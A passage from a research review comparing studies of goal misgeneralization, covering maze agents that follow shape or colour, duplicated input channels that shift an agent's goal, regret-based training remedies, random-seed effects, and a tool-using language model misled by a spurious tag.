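where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model starts every agent with the same slightly negative numbers in w. It then simulates training by adjusting w until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from the w reached at the end of the first. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents. It picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

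The fitted strengths show why agents usually followed shape over colour, and when they didn't. The model gives the cross a strength of 8.9 and the plus sign and ring 6.1 each, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. After training on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross a value of about 0.6 and a red diamond about −0.9, so the agent should reach the blue cross about four and a half times as often. After training on a red diamond, it gives a red cross and a blue diamond almost equal values, with the red cross slightly higher. The real agents differed in the same direction. The one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

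Agents also kept some preference for the features of earlier goals. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agent learned less from the second. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond produced only a weak preference for crosses. In the model, this happens because a red cross already has some value to an agent that likes red, so w needs only a small change to reach the target. A version of the model without the first goal was right in only 77.3% of pairs. A version that included both goals but not their order was right in 87.1%, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order.

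### Why the two maze studies need not conflict

The typical agent in the case study seemed to prefer colour to shape, the reverse of what Brown and Young found, but the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 5 × 5 squares | 8 × 8 squares |
| Agent's image | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| One square | About 13 × 13 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
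| Training | 10 million steps | 3 million steps per goal |
| Goals in training | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Agents per training setup | 100 or 512 | 1 |
| Test episodes per pair | 1,000 | 100 |

Image size is unlikely to be the reason, since the objects were about equally large in both. The networks may matter more. Brown and Young used a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and they warn that shape's advantage may reflect the biases of such networks.

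Brown and Young also used different colours. Red, green and blue each fill one colour channel and black fills none, so their agents never had to find a goal that fills two, as yellow does.

The colour of the maze floor may be just as important. It was probably white, because black objects had to show up on it and Brown and Young reserved grey for the agent. On a white floor, red, blue and black crosses all appear as the same dark cross in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel would go to all three and would seem to follow shape. On the black backgrounds of the case study, a red line and a blue line appear in different channels, so an agent with the same habit of relying on one channel would miss one of the lines and would seem to follow colour instead.

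No one has tested this explanation, but the fitted numbers are compatible with it. In the model, training on red, green or blue makes black more valuable, and black is dark in every channel. Training on any one of those three colours makes the other two slightly less valuable.

Chance is harder to rule out because Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed. They argue that the many related training setups partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less convincing for the contrast between the red-cross and red-diamond agents, which may have differed because of their seeds as well as their goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used hundreds of seeds but only three training goals.

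### Extra channels for the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that encoding can change what an agent pursues, by changing the encoding while keeping the task the same. In their maze, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese lies on a dish in most training levels, so going to the dish works just as well in those levels. Instead of a colour picture, the agent receives a stack of separate grids for the walls, mouse, cheese and dish.

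The cheese always had one grid, while the dish had one or more identical copies. With a single copy, ordinary training usually produced agents that went for the cheese, even when few levels separated the two objects. With extra copies, agents were much more likely to go for the dish. The copies added no information, since each showed the same position, but they made the dish more prominent in the input. The agents still found their way to the dish, so this is a change of goal.

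The experiment supports the general idea behind the colour-channel hypothesis, but not its details. The copies favoured one of two competing objects, whereas both channels of a yellow line show the same line, with its colour and shape together. The experiment also doesn't show that individual agents settle on one copy and ignore the others, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek suppose many of their agents did with the red and green channels.

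Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each level, they estimate the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An automated adversary then fills training with high-regret levels. An agent that always runs to the dish has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on more of those levels until running to the dish no longer earns a high score.

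In a related maze, where the cheese usually lay in one corner, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some with less. They can fail when the training set has no such levels, because an adversary that can only select or copy levels cannot create them. One version solved this by editing levels to move the cheese away from its usual place.

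The yellow-line maze would need that kind of editing because none of its training levels separated colour from shape. Even then, the designer would have to decide whether to reward lines or yellow things before the adversary could calculate regret.

### What changes when only the seed changes

Ritter and colleagues trained their classifier 15 times with different seeds. All 15 versions were almost equally accurate, and their accuracy was not significantly correlated with how strongly they favoured shape. On the laboratory photographs, the share of shape matches averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. That is two or three of the 50 sets of photographs, though Ritter and colleagues call the variability strong. All the networks favoured shape, but the seed affected how strongly. The result shows that classifiers can perform equally well and still differ in how strongly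 they prefer one feature to another. It doesn't concern goals, because a classifier doesn't pursue any.

When Scimeca and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times, the order of preference hardly changed. One would expect this if colour was so much easier to learn that the networks learned it from nearly every starting point. Seeds should matter more when two solutions are about equally easy to find, which may be why the case study's agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines on black backgrounds.

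For reinforcement learning in language models, the evidence concerns performance. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The first reward led to a score of 0.520 and the second to 0.549, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and silence equal weight. This difference was smaller than the variation among three runs that used the first reward with different seeds.

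Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare training runs rather than test items. Testing one model on thousands more conversations would measure that model more exactly, but would not show what another training run might have produced. The same applies to the 102 test runs in the 2022 maze experiment. But Mendi and Bent measured how well their models decided when to speak, and did not find that a change of seed gave a model a different goal.

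### A misleading tag in a language-model agent

Confounded cues also affect language models that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. They gave every factual question an irrelevant tag, such as one that looked like a label from a web index. The model could therefore learn to search when a question needed facts or when it saw the tag, much as a maze agent could learn to pursue lines or yellow things.

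Yang and colleagues then put the tag on a set of school-level maths problems. The model searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the change in searching. The model was still solving the problems it was given, only by a different method, so it would be a stretch to call this a changed goal.

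The effect depended on the tag and the task. Attaching programming-related tags to the maths problems in training did not make the model run much more code on factual questions. The model improved at the factual questions during training but made little progress on the maths, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a misleading cue affects the model only once it has learned to use the tool well. When they put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the tag's meaning mattered too.

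They also varied how reliably the cue, in this case an instruction about answer format, went with factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with this cue called for a search, the cue still raised unnecessary searches on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels had made a large difference. One likely reason is that an agent loses its reward if it runs past the coin, whereas a model that searches unnecessarily still gets its full reward if it answers correctly. When Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge each tool call and penalized the unnecessary ones, the effect of the tags almost disappeared.

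Each of these results comes from a single training run. The drop from +39.2 points to almost nothing under the penalty is probably too large to be due to the random seed. The sharp threshold between 70% and 80% is much less certain, because one unusual run on either side could have produced it.

### Is the maze study irrelevant?

The reviewer who doubted the case study's relevance has a point about its particular findings. Few people need to know whether an agent detects a yellow line using the red or green channel, and the apparent preference for colour did not carry over even to another set of simple mazes.

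Ramanauskas asked in reply for more studies of this kind, and the best argument for them is Brown and Young's work with equally artificial mazes. No single agent in that work matters, but together the agents revealed regularities that let the model predict agents left out of the fitting with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect of the duplicated dish would also be hard to isolate in a more realistic system, where changing the input usually changes the task as well.

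The case study's most striking result is that the random seed can determine which object a competent agent pursues. No study has yet shown the same effect in larger systems. Yang and colleagues' experiment is suitable for looking for it because each run took only 30 training steps on four processors. A laboratory could repeat the same run with a hundred seeds and count how many of the models learned to follow the tag.
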